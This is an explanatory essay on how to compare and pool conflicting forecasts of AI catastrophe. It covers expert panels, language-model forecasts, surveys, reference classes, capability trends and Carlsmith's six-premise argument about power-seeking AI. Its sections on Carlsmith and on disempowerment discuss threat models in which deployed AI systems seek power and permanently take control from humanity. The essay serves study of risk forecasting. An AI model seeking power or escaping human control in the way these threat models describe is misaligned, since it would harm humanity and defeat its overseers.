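# Combining conflicting AI risk estimates from outside-view and inside-view methods

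## What the competing estimates are and the terms used to compare them

Several forecasting projects define an AI catastrophe as an event caused by artificial intelligence that kills at least 10% of the people alive. No such event has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from a record of past cases. Some researchers take an outside view, which places AI in a class of similar cases or on a measured trend, such as the growth in what AI systems can do. The inside view reasons through the particular causes of the case itself, and researchers who take it write threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause the harm. Surveys and expert panels collect probabilities from people who may have used either approach. The resulting estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Anyone who wants to use them has to pick one, keep them separate, or pool them, which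 means combining several probabilities for the same event into one by a fixed rule.

### The estimates

Five estimates show the size of the disagreement. Two come from the Forecasting Research Institute. One is from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose latest questions on catastrophe appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The other is from its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of forecasts by language models introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The third comes from a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The fourth is a personal figure that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at the AI company Anthropic, posted and that Shendruk quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). The fifth is a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,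 on which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a mathematical model.

| Who | Method | Event | Date of estimate | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | Expert panel | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | May–June 2026 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| AIRO (median of four models) | Forecasts by language models | AI-caused event kills at least 10% of people | September 2026 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
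| AI researchers (median) | Survey | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 2023 | None stated | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | Personal judgement | AI kills all humans | September 2026 | Ten years | More than 10% |
| AI Futures Project | Threat model (worked example) | Catastrophe during a full-speed AI takeoff | Cited October 2026 | The 18 months of the takeoff | 75% |

The estimates in the table cover different events and time horizons, which explains only part of the spread. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, while the LEAP estimates are for the death of a tenth of humanity. Extinction is a much narrower event, so on the same evidence Hubinger's number should be smaller. A straight line between the LEAP figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 0.8% for late 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" is at least twelve times as high.

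A cleaner comparison comes from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, extinction or a ruin from which humanity could not recover). The participants who were worried about AI gave 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters (forecasters with an excellent record on short-range questions), gave 0.12%. Both groups were estimating the same event by the same date, and the worried group's estimate was about 167 times higher.

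*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer a round of questions every month. The catastrophe figures come from the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents give written reasons for their numbers. The table shows the median expert forecasts made without any assumption about how fast AI progresses; the panel also gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

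AIRO replaces the experts with language models. It selects the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, and allows only one model per family. It then reports the unweighted median of their forecasts. On 10 September 2026 the four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because the median of four forecasts is the midpoint of the middle two, both of those must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, which puts Opus 5 well below the other three.

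Both projects also asked about a catastrophe of this size from any cause. For 2050, the LEAP experts gave 4.2% and the AIRO median was 8.5%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves 2.2 percentage points for LEAP and 2.5 for AIRO. This subtraction is only approximate, because the median respondent may differ between questions. It suggests that the experts' and the models' estimates differ mainly on the risk from AI and are nearly the same for other causes.

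Researchers' personal estimates tend to be higher, and their terms are often looser. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put human extinction at about 50% without stating a horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Alex Turner, another former Google DeepMind researcher, told a summit in October 2026 that the ten-year chance was one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10%. Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, described the risk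 in words. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That may be an informed judgement, but someone would have to convert it into a probability before pooling it with other estimates.

The event and date attached to an estimate can also change as people repeat it, and an estimate that has lost them is not ready to be combined with others. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as applying "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as the chance of destruction by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an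 Amodei estimate of 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could fall well short of extinction.

### How each kind of source arrives at a number

A trend extrapolation fits a curve to a measured series and extends it. For example, if the longest task an AI system can complete takes a person one hour, and that length doubles every six months, it will reach sixteen hours after two years. This is a forecast of capability, so a further step is needed to estimate the chance of catastrophe. That chance is the probability that AI crosses some threshold by a given date times the probability of catastrophe if it does, plus the probability that it does not cross the threshold times the probability of catastrophe in that case.

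LEAP's timing forecasts allow a rough illustration, although they are expert judgements, not fitted curves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system that can handle at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050. Multiplying 80% by one half gives a 40% chance by that year. If all of the panel's 2% risk of catastrophe by 2050 lay in futures with such a system, the risk within those futures would be 2% divided by 40%, or 5%. Trend data can help estimate the 40% but provide little evidence about the 5%, which depends on judgement.

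AIRO tries to measure the link more directly. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk assuming the score reaches the 75th percentile of its own forecast. On that assumption, the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This increase from faster progress is far smaller than the gap between the sceptical and the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration.

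A survey or panel collects a probability from each respondent, and the statistic used to summarise the answers is already a pooling rule. Grace and colleagues sent several versions of their question to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Reporting the mean instead of the median therefore makes the headline estimate three times as high, because a minority of very large answers pulls the mean up.

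Answers to questions about dates need more processing. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents gave three year-probability pairs for each milestone. Analysts fit a continuous distribution to each person's pairs and then aggregate the distributions. Both steps involve choices that the respondents did not make.

Estimates also vary with the wording of the question and how respondents are recruited. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51% across the versions of the question that Grace and colleagues used. When organisers put a close variant to people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the researchers'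 5% partly to the audience's self-selection, and partly to the changed wording and more than two years of AI progress in between. Kauk put the researchers' question, word for word, to 241 language models and obtained a median of 10%, though those answers probably reflect published polls. The researchers' own answers are now three years old. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, covered a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but that result doesn't provide a probability estimate.

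A threat model splits the route to catastrophe into steps. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, names the transitions that an extinction forecast has to cover: AI acquires dangerous capabilities, somebody deploys them, they defeat the safeguards, and humanity dies as a result. If each step independently had a 50% chance, the total would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. For example, if success at the first step raised the chance of each later one to 80%, the total would be about 26%.

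*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead treats the route as a danger that builds up over time. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI goes from automating programming to outdoing the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe during that time. The paper converts this probability into a cumulative hazard, which is the risk rate summed over time, using the formula −ln(1 − p). The result is 1.39 for 75%, and 0.51 for the 40% that the example assigns to a regime in which developers must make a safety case. Spread evenly over 18 months, a hazard of 1.39 would mean a risk of about 7% in each month. The paper instead ties the hazard to capability, and the rate climbs so steeply that a month at its final level would carry a risk of about 70%. This kind of model can help estimate how a pause would change the danger, but it can't support the 75% figure, which was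 an assumption that the paper scaled the hazard to match.

### Probability, odds and log odds

A probability can describe a frequency or express a degree of belief about a single event, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the figures above are degrees of belief. Someone who gives 2% considers the event exactly as likely as drawing the one marked ticket from a box of fifty. Shendruk objects that "p(doom)", the nickname for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction, has no data behind it. This is correct as a point about frequencies, but these estimates don't report frequencies.

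The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, a probability of 2% has log odds of ln(1/49), or about −3.89. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, and log odds fall without limit as the probability approaches zero.

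| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.3% | 1 to 332 | −5.81 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | +1.10 |

Estimates of 0.1% and 1% differ by 0.9 percentage points, which looks negligible next to estimates of 20% or 50%. In log odds they differ by 2.31, about as much as 1% differs from 9%, or 50% from 91%. A rise of 0.9 points from 50% changes the log odds by only 0.04.

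Log odds matter because evidence of the same strength shifts them by the same amount, whatever the starting estimate. The prior is the probability a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Evidence with a ratio of about ten moves one person from 0.1% to 1% and another from 1% to 9%, and both shifts are the same size in log odds. Expected harm, however, is proportional to the probability itself. If the event would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, each percentage point of risk adds eight million expected deaths, so the move from 1% to 9% adds far more expected harm than the move from 0.1% to 1%.

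### Pooling and scoring

The two simplest pooling rules are the linear pool, which takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which takes the weighted mean of the log odds. If one source gives 20% and a sceptic gives 0.1%, with equal weights, the linear pool is 10.05% and the logarithmic pool is 1.6%. If the sceptic moves to 1%, the linear pool rises only to 10.5%, but the logarithmic pool roughly triples, to 4.8%. One of the main disputes over which rule to use is whether a sceptic's exact figure should have that much influence.

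A measure for comparing the accuracy of forecasts or rules must not reward people for misstating their views. A proper scoring rule meets this condition because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes 2% expects a score of 0.0196 by stating 2%, 0.026 by stating 10%, and 0.020 by stating zero. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurred, a forecaster at 0.1% would receive a penalty of 6.9 and one at 1% a penalty of 4.6, while their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.980. Since no AI catastrophe has occurred, evidence on accuracy has to come from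 other questions.

Knowing that forecasters score well is not enough to decide how to combine their estimates. Two people might both start from a prior of 0.5% and arrive at 2%. If they read the same report, the second opinion adds nothing, and 2% is a sensible combined figure. If each found separate evidence, each piece has a likelihood ratio of about four, and together they should raise the odds by a factor of about sixteen, to a probability between 7% and 8%. Because the stated estimates are the same in both cases, the rule for combining them has to depend on where they came from. The central question in combining estimates of AI risk is which features of the sources should decide that rule.

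## What separates an inside view from an outside view

Forecasters often propose giving outside-view estimates of AI risk more weight than inside-view ones. The case for this comes from psychological research on how people plan ordinary projects. In the late 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people predict from what they know about the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. One result is the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to finish sooner than comparable projects did. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) called predicting from the details of the case the inside view, and predicting from the outcomes of similar cases the outside view.

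### The curriculum project

Their example is a team that Kahneman worked with in 1976 to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage. About a year in, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development (later named in his *Beware the ‘inside view’* as Seymour Fox) how long other teams had needed from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also judged Kahneman's team slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

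The expert had presumably also written down a figure between 18 and 30 months, even though he already knew the histories that contradicted it. In this case, taking the outside view led him to use what he knew, without adding any new information.

Kahneman and Lovallo argued that the outside view was much more likely to give a realistic estimate if people applied both methods with equal skill. The curriculum team was well placed to use it because its expert knew of several similar projects, knew how each had ended, and could think of no advantage his own team had over them. Nobody forecasting advanced AI has a set of past cases that are as closely comparable and whose outcomes are known.

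It is also unclear whether this research should raise or lower estimates of AI risk. Planners go wrong because they picture one path to success and overlook the many ways events could depart from it. The research suggests lowering the probability of a detailed scenario in which AI destroys humanity, but it also suggests that a developer's plan for keeping a powerful system safe is more likely to fail than the developer thinks, which raises the risk.

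### The reference class problem

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected base rates from several reference classes of past cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table gives fifty-year rates of extinction, or the nearest equivalent, for four of these classes. Each class can be counted in several ways, and the last column gives the weighted arithmetic mean of the resulting rates.

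| Reference class | Bad outcome | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly arrived, more capable species | The species dies out | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening technologies of the past | Humans die out | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defect | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Humans die out | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

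The mean for displaced species is more than 1,200 times the mean for alleged extinction threats. People who think of AI as a new intelligent species and people who think of it as the latest in a series of predicted catastrophes can both cite past cases. Their estimates will differ by more than those of the sceptics and the worried participants did in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

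Choices within a class can matter nearly as much. About half of all species of large land animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only newcomer that resembles superhuman AI, the base rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers the eight species of great apes, and knows of no extinctions that the others caused. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primates gives 0.11%. The right divisor depends on whether AI would share whatever made humans so much more destructive than gorillas, which we can't learn by counting extinctions.

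Past technologies pose another difficulty, because none of them has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which has the same effect as adding half a catastrophe and half a safe case to the historical record. After n safe technologies, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). Seven safe technologies would give 6.3% and 81 would give 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how finely someone divides up the history of technology, and on the half a catastrophe that the prior adds.

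Critics say that this kind of argument ends in "reference-class tennis", where each side keeps answering with its own preferred class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. The resulting priors for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which makes both a negligible risk and near-certain doom hard to defend from past cases alone. But to call one class more plausible than another, a forecaster has to argue about how AI would cause harm, so choosing an outside view takes inside-view reasoning. Freitas-Groff, for example, gives displaced species the most weight, partly because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general and so apply to other intelligent species.

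### Choosing a trend

A trend offers more data than a few loose analogies, but a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. On 14 January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours. Recent growth looked faster, at about tenfold a year according to *METR Time Horizons*, which would have given roughly 48 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40.

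Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Cotra relied more on a count of solved tasks. Of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. By contrast, Cotra had overestimated progress in 2025 on nearly every benchmark in a set of registered forecasts.

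The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts extend the wrong series. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own research work. The comparison uses an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the 50% in Cotra's forecast. For the same models, the benchmark-based lengths are 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. For the best models of early September, Naam's benchmark extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes of real work. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers leaving out the messier parts of a job because they need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. The comparison omits Anthropic, another leading developer, which has not published comparable data.

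If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would mainly mean a delay of a little over three years if time horizons grow threefold a year, or about a year and a half if they grow tenfold. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal measure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If so, the underlying trend is slower, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the benchmark forecast.

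Cotra and Naam may both be right about the tasks they have in mind. Cotra points out that AI agents had already written a C compiler and done other precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, so the measured time horizon was too short for that kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026, time horizons on software engineering tasks that are easy to check will be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still treats METR's trend, despite its flaws, as the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Forecasting catastrophe also requires judging which kinds of work an AI would have to master before it became dangerous.

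### Carlsmith's six premises

That judgement belongs in a threat model. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Carlsmith worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is one of the most fully argued examples. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

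Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked a group of them to review the report and estimate the same six probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The right-hand column shows the group's medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
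| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
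| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith explains each number. For example, he gives alignment difficulty only 40% because he expects testing to expose many problems, and liability, regulation and public anger to discourage companies from deploying doubtful systems. For disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control. When he entered the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

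The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their probabilities for these three premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. But they were much less worried about what happens after deployment, where the remaining probabilities multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him, a difference of about fifty times. The largest gap on a single premise was over disempowerment, which Carlsmith rated eight times as likely. In effect, the superforecasters thought dangerous systems were quite likely but expected people to contain them. They also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith regards as largely philosophical. Without that premise, the overall probabilities are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so most of the disagreement remains.

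The breakdown also shows that a capability trend could do little to settle the disagreement. If AI progress made the timelines and incentives premises certain, Carlsmith's 2021 product would rise to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.3%, and the ratio between them would grow from 25 to 34. Cotra's trend or Naam's could bring the two sides together only if it also changed someone's mind about how people would respond to AI systems that had begun to cause damage.

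### Does multiplying many steps bias the answer?

Some critics think Carlsmith's method made his answer too low. The objection goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. His essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

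Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People don't fully consider what they would have learned by the time a late stage arrived. If Trump had been winning for months, for example, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. People also forget that an outcome might be reached by other routes, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Even slight caution of this kind compounds over several steps. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the probability of all six is 53%, but a forecaster who gives each step 80% will get 26%.

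In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, calls 5% much too low. He thinks that several different failures could each lead to disaster, so the risks should accumulate. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, with Soares's, in which any one of many is enough. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related criticism in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He would ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, and he suspects that Carlsmith's question, what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, leads readers to lower numbers.

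Carlsmith accepts part of this. He calls his figure a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise failed, and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also redid the estimate with three premises, given probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he deliberately kept the versions consistent. His main reply is that a single overall guess makes it easy to overlook how many things have to happen for the predicted event to occur. He repeats this in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

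Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics will work as an especially bad example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method more generally and points out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He concedes that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and he trusts such estimates less for that reason. But two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and in Kaufman's experience this works much better than guessing the final rate directly.

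A forecaster can also inflate a probability in the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this happens when someone lists many separate ways for an event to occur. Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a modest-looking 10% chance, combine to give a 65% chance. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, uses a similar calculation in an early 2026 dispute over a blogger's five-stage estimate of 2.6%. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, which might sound like a cautious outside view, it has a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Harms concludes that dividing a story into stages is already an inside view, and that a forecaster who has done so can't fall back on a generic number for each stage.

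The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% was five times the product of their median estimates for the six steps, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of each person's product. Even if all of it were bias, it could not explain why the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith, who multiplied the same six steps. The possibility of bias is a good reason to ask forecasters for a direct estimate as well as a staged one, but nobody has shown that staged estimates need a fixed upward correction.

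### What the two labels cover

Carlsmith's model is hard to classify as purely an inside view. His 65% for timelines drew on Open Philanthropy's studies of AI progress and on expert opinion. He also tried to adjust his probabilities for two general doubts, which he calls outside-view doubts: very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually worried about it. Averaging his 5% with an outside-view estimate would repeat some of this adjustment.

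Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks the terms "inside view" and "outside view" have become too loose to use. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he lists what people had described to him as outside views, including reference classes and trend extrapolation, but also deference to large groups, intuitive corrections for bias, priors taken from gut feeling, and the sense that an idea is too strange to be true. His list of inside views ranges from detailed causal models to deference to a few trusted people. Cotra's model of AI timelines appears on both lists. His rough impression is that only a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, yet the others gained credibility from research on reference classes. He also thinks the outside view works best where there are many past cases, so he considers it backwards to claim, as people commonly do, that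 forecasters must take an outside view of AI because it is unprecedented.

Some readers defended the distinction in reviews of the essay. One argued that people misuse plenty of good concepts and that the remedy is to ask people what they mean. Another still found it useful to separate reasoning from patterns (the outside view) from reasoning about mechanisms (the inside view), without assuming that either was better. The second reader's approach is a reasonable way to keep the terms, but it drops the claim that one view deserves more weight.

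Kokotajlo objects especially to forecasters who make an outside-view estimate and an inside-view estimate and then average them with intuitive weights. He says that the forecasting tournaments don't support this practice. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best known of them, advises starting from a base rate and adjusting it. This treats the base rate as a prior, which is sounder but doesn't remove the reference class problem. If the details of AI multiply the odds by ten, a prior of 0.03% becomes 0.3% and a prior of 4% becomes 29%. Freitas-Groff gets roughly those two priors by averaging the same set of reference classes, the lower with a geometric mean and the higher with an arithmetic mean.

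Weighting estimates by label is a problem because the label "outside view" does not specify a reference class, and the choice of class can matter far more than the weight. Suppose a forecaster gives the outside view 70% of the weight in a logarithmic pool and gives the rest to Carlsmith's 5%, ignoring the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe. If the reference class is displaced species, the result is about 6%. If it is alleged extinction threats, the result is about 0.04%, some 140 times lower. Cutting the outside view's weight to 50% in the second case raises the result only to 0.17%.

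The same estimate can be labeled an inside view or an outside view. The superforecasters reached their 1% by working through a causal argument one premise at a time, which makes it an inside view. Someone who relied on the figure because of their forecasting records would be deferring to a group, which many people call an outside view. A rule that assigns weights by label could therefore give the same number either 70% or 30%. In the curriculum project, the expert's estimate of seven to ten years deserved heavy weight because several finished projects supported it and he knew of no reason why his own team would be faster. To get heavy weight, an estimate of AI risk needs comparable support, either from close past cases or from the method's accuracy on similar questions whose answers are now known.

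## When estimates concern different events or different steps

Two estimates conflict only if they give different probabilities to the same event by the same date. LEAP's experts, for example, gave a median probability of 62% that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave 2% to AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. Any catastrophe of the second kind also counts as an event of the first kind, so one person can consistently hold both views. Dividing 2% by 62% gives a chance of roughly 3% that, if at least one event of the first kind happens by 2050, the far larger catastrophe does too.

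The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, while the general public gave it 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They disagreed about how easily harm could grow to the larger threshold, and some expected warning events to prompt protective rules first. On that view, small disasters make a large one less likely, so no fixed ratio can convert a forecast of one into a forecast of the other.

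### What counts as a catastrophe

Among the recent surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest definition. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, it asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Assuming that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, they gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%).

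These figures are about seventy times LEAP's 0.3% for 2030. But the Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms or privacy. MIT FutureTech's detailed results show that the instructions told experts to use the highest level of severity that applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone, which helps explain why false information reached 12.8%.

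The financial and death thresholds in the Delphi study and LEAP are also far from equivalent. AIRO's smaller-harm questions equate $220 billion of damage with 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, 22 times its financial threshold of $100 billion, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. In LEAP's smaller-harm question, the death threshold is much easier to reach, because 50 deaths would correspond to only $110 million, about a nine-hundredth of the $100 billion alternative.

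Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match across areas of harm and that different experts may have had different areas in mind. They also warn against inferring from the 18 risks that at least one catastrophe is likely, which they did not ask about. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the categories overlap. A catastrophe in which an AI helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two risks would count some outcomes twice.

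News coverage can describe the event more narrowly than the original question did. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that might cost millions of lives. That summary leaves out the financial and political routes to the same rating. A reader who compared one in five with LEAP's 0.3% would attribute the whole gap to the experts' beliefs, although part of it comes from differences between the questions.

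### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

The outcomes that people call an AI catastrophe include extinction, mass death (the killing of more than a tenth of humanity) and disempowerment (the permanent loss of human power). Extinction is the narrowest. If AI killed everyone within a few years, it would also have caused the other two, so extinction of that kind can't be more likely than either of them. Mass death and disempowerment can each happen without the other, so either could be the more likely. For example, an AI-designed plague could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge, or an AI could take lasting control and kill few people.

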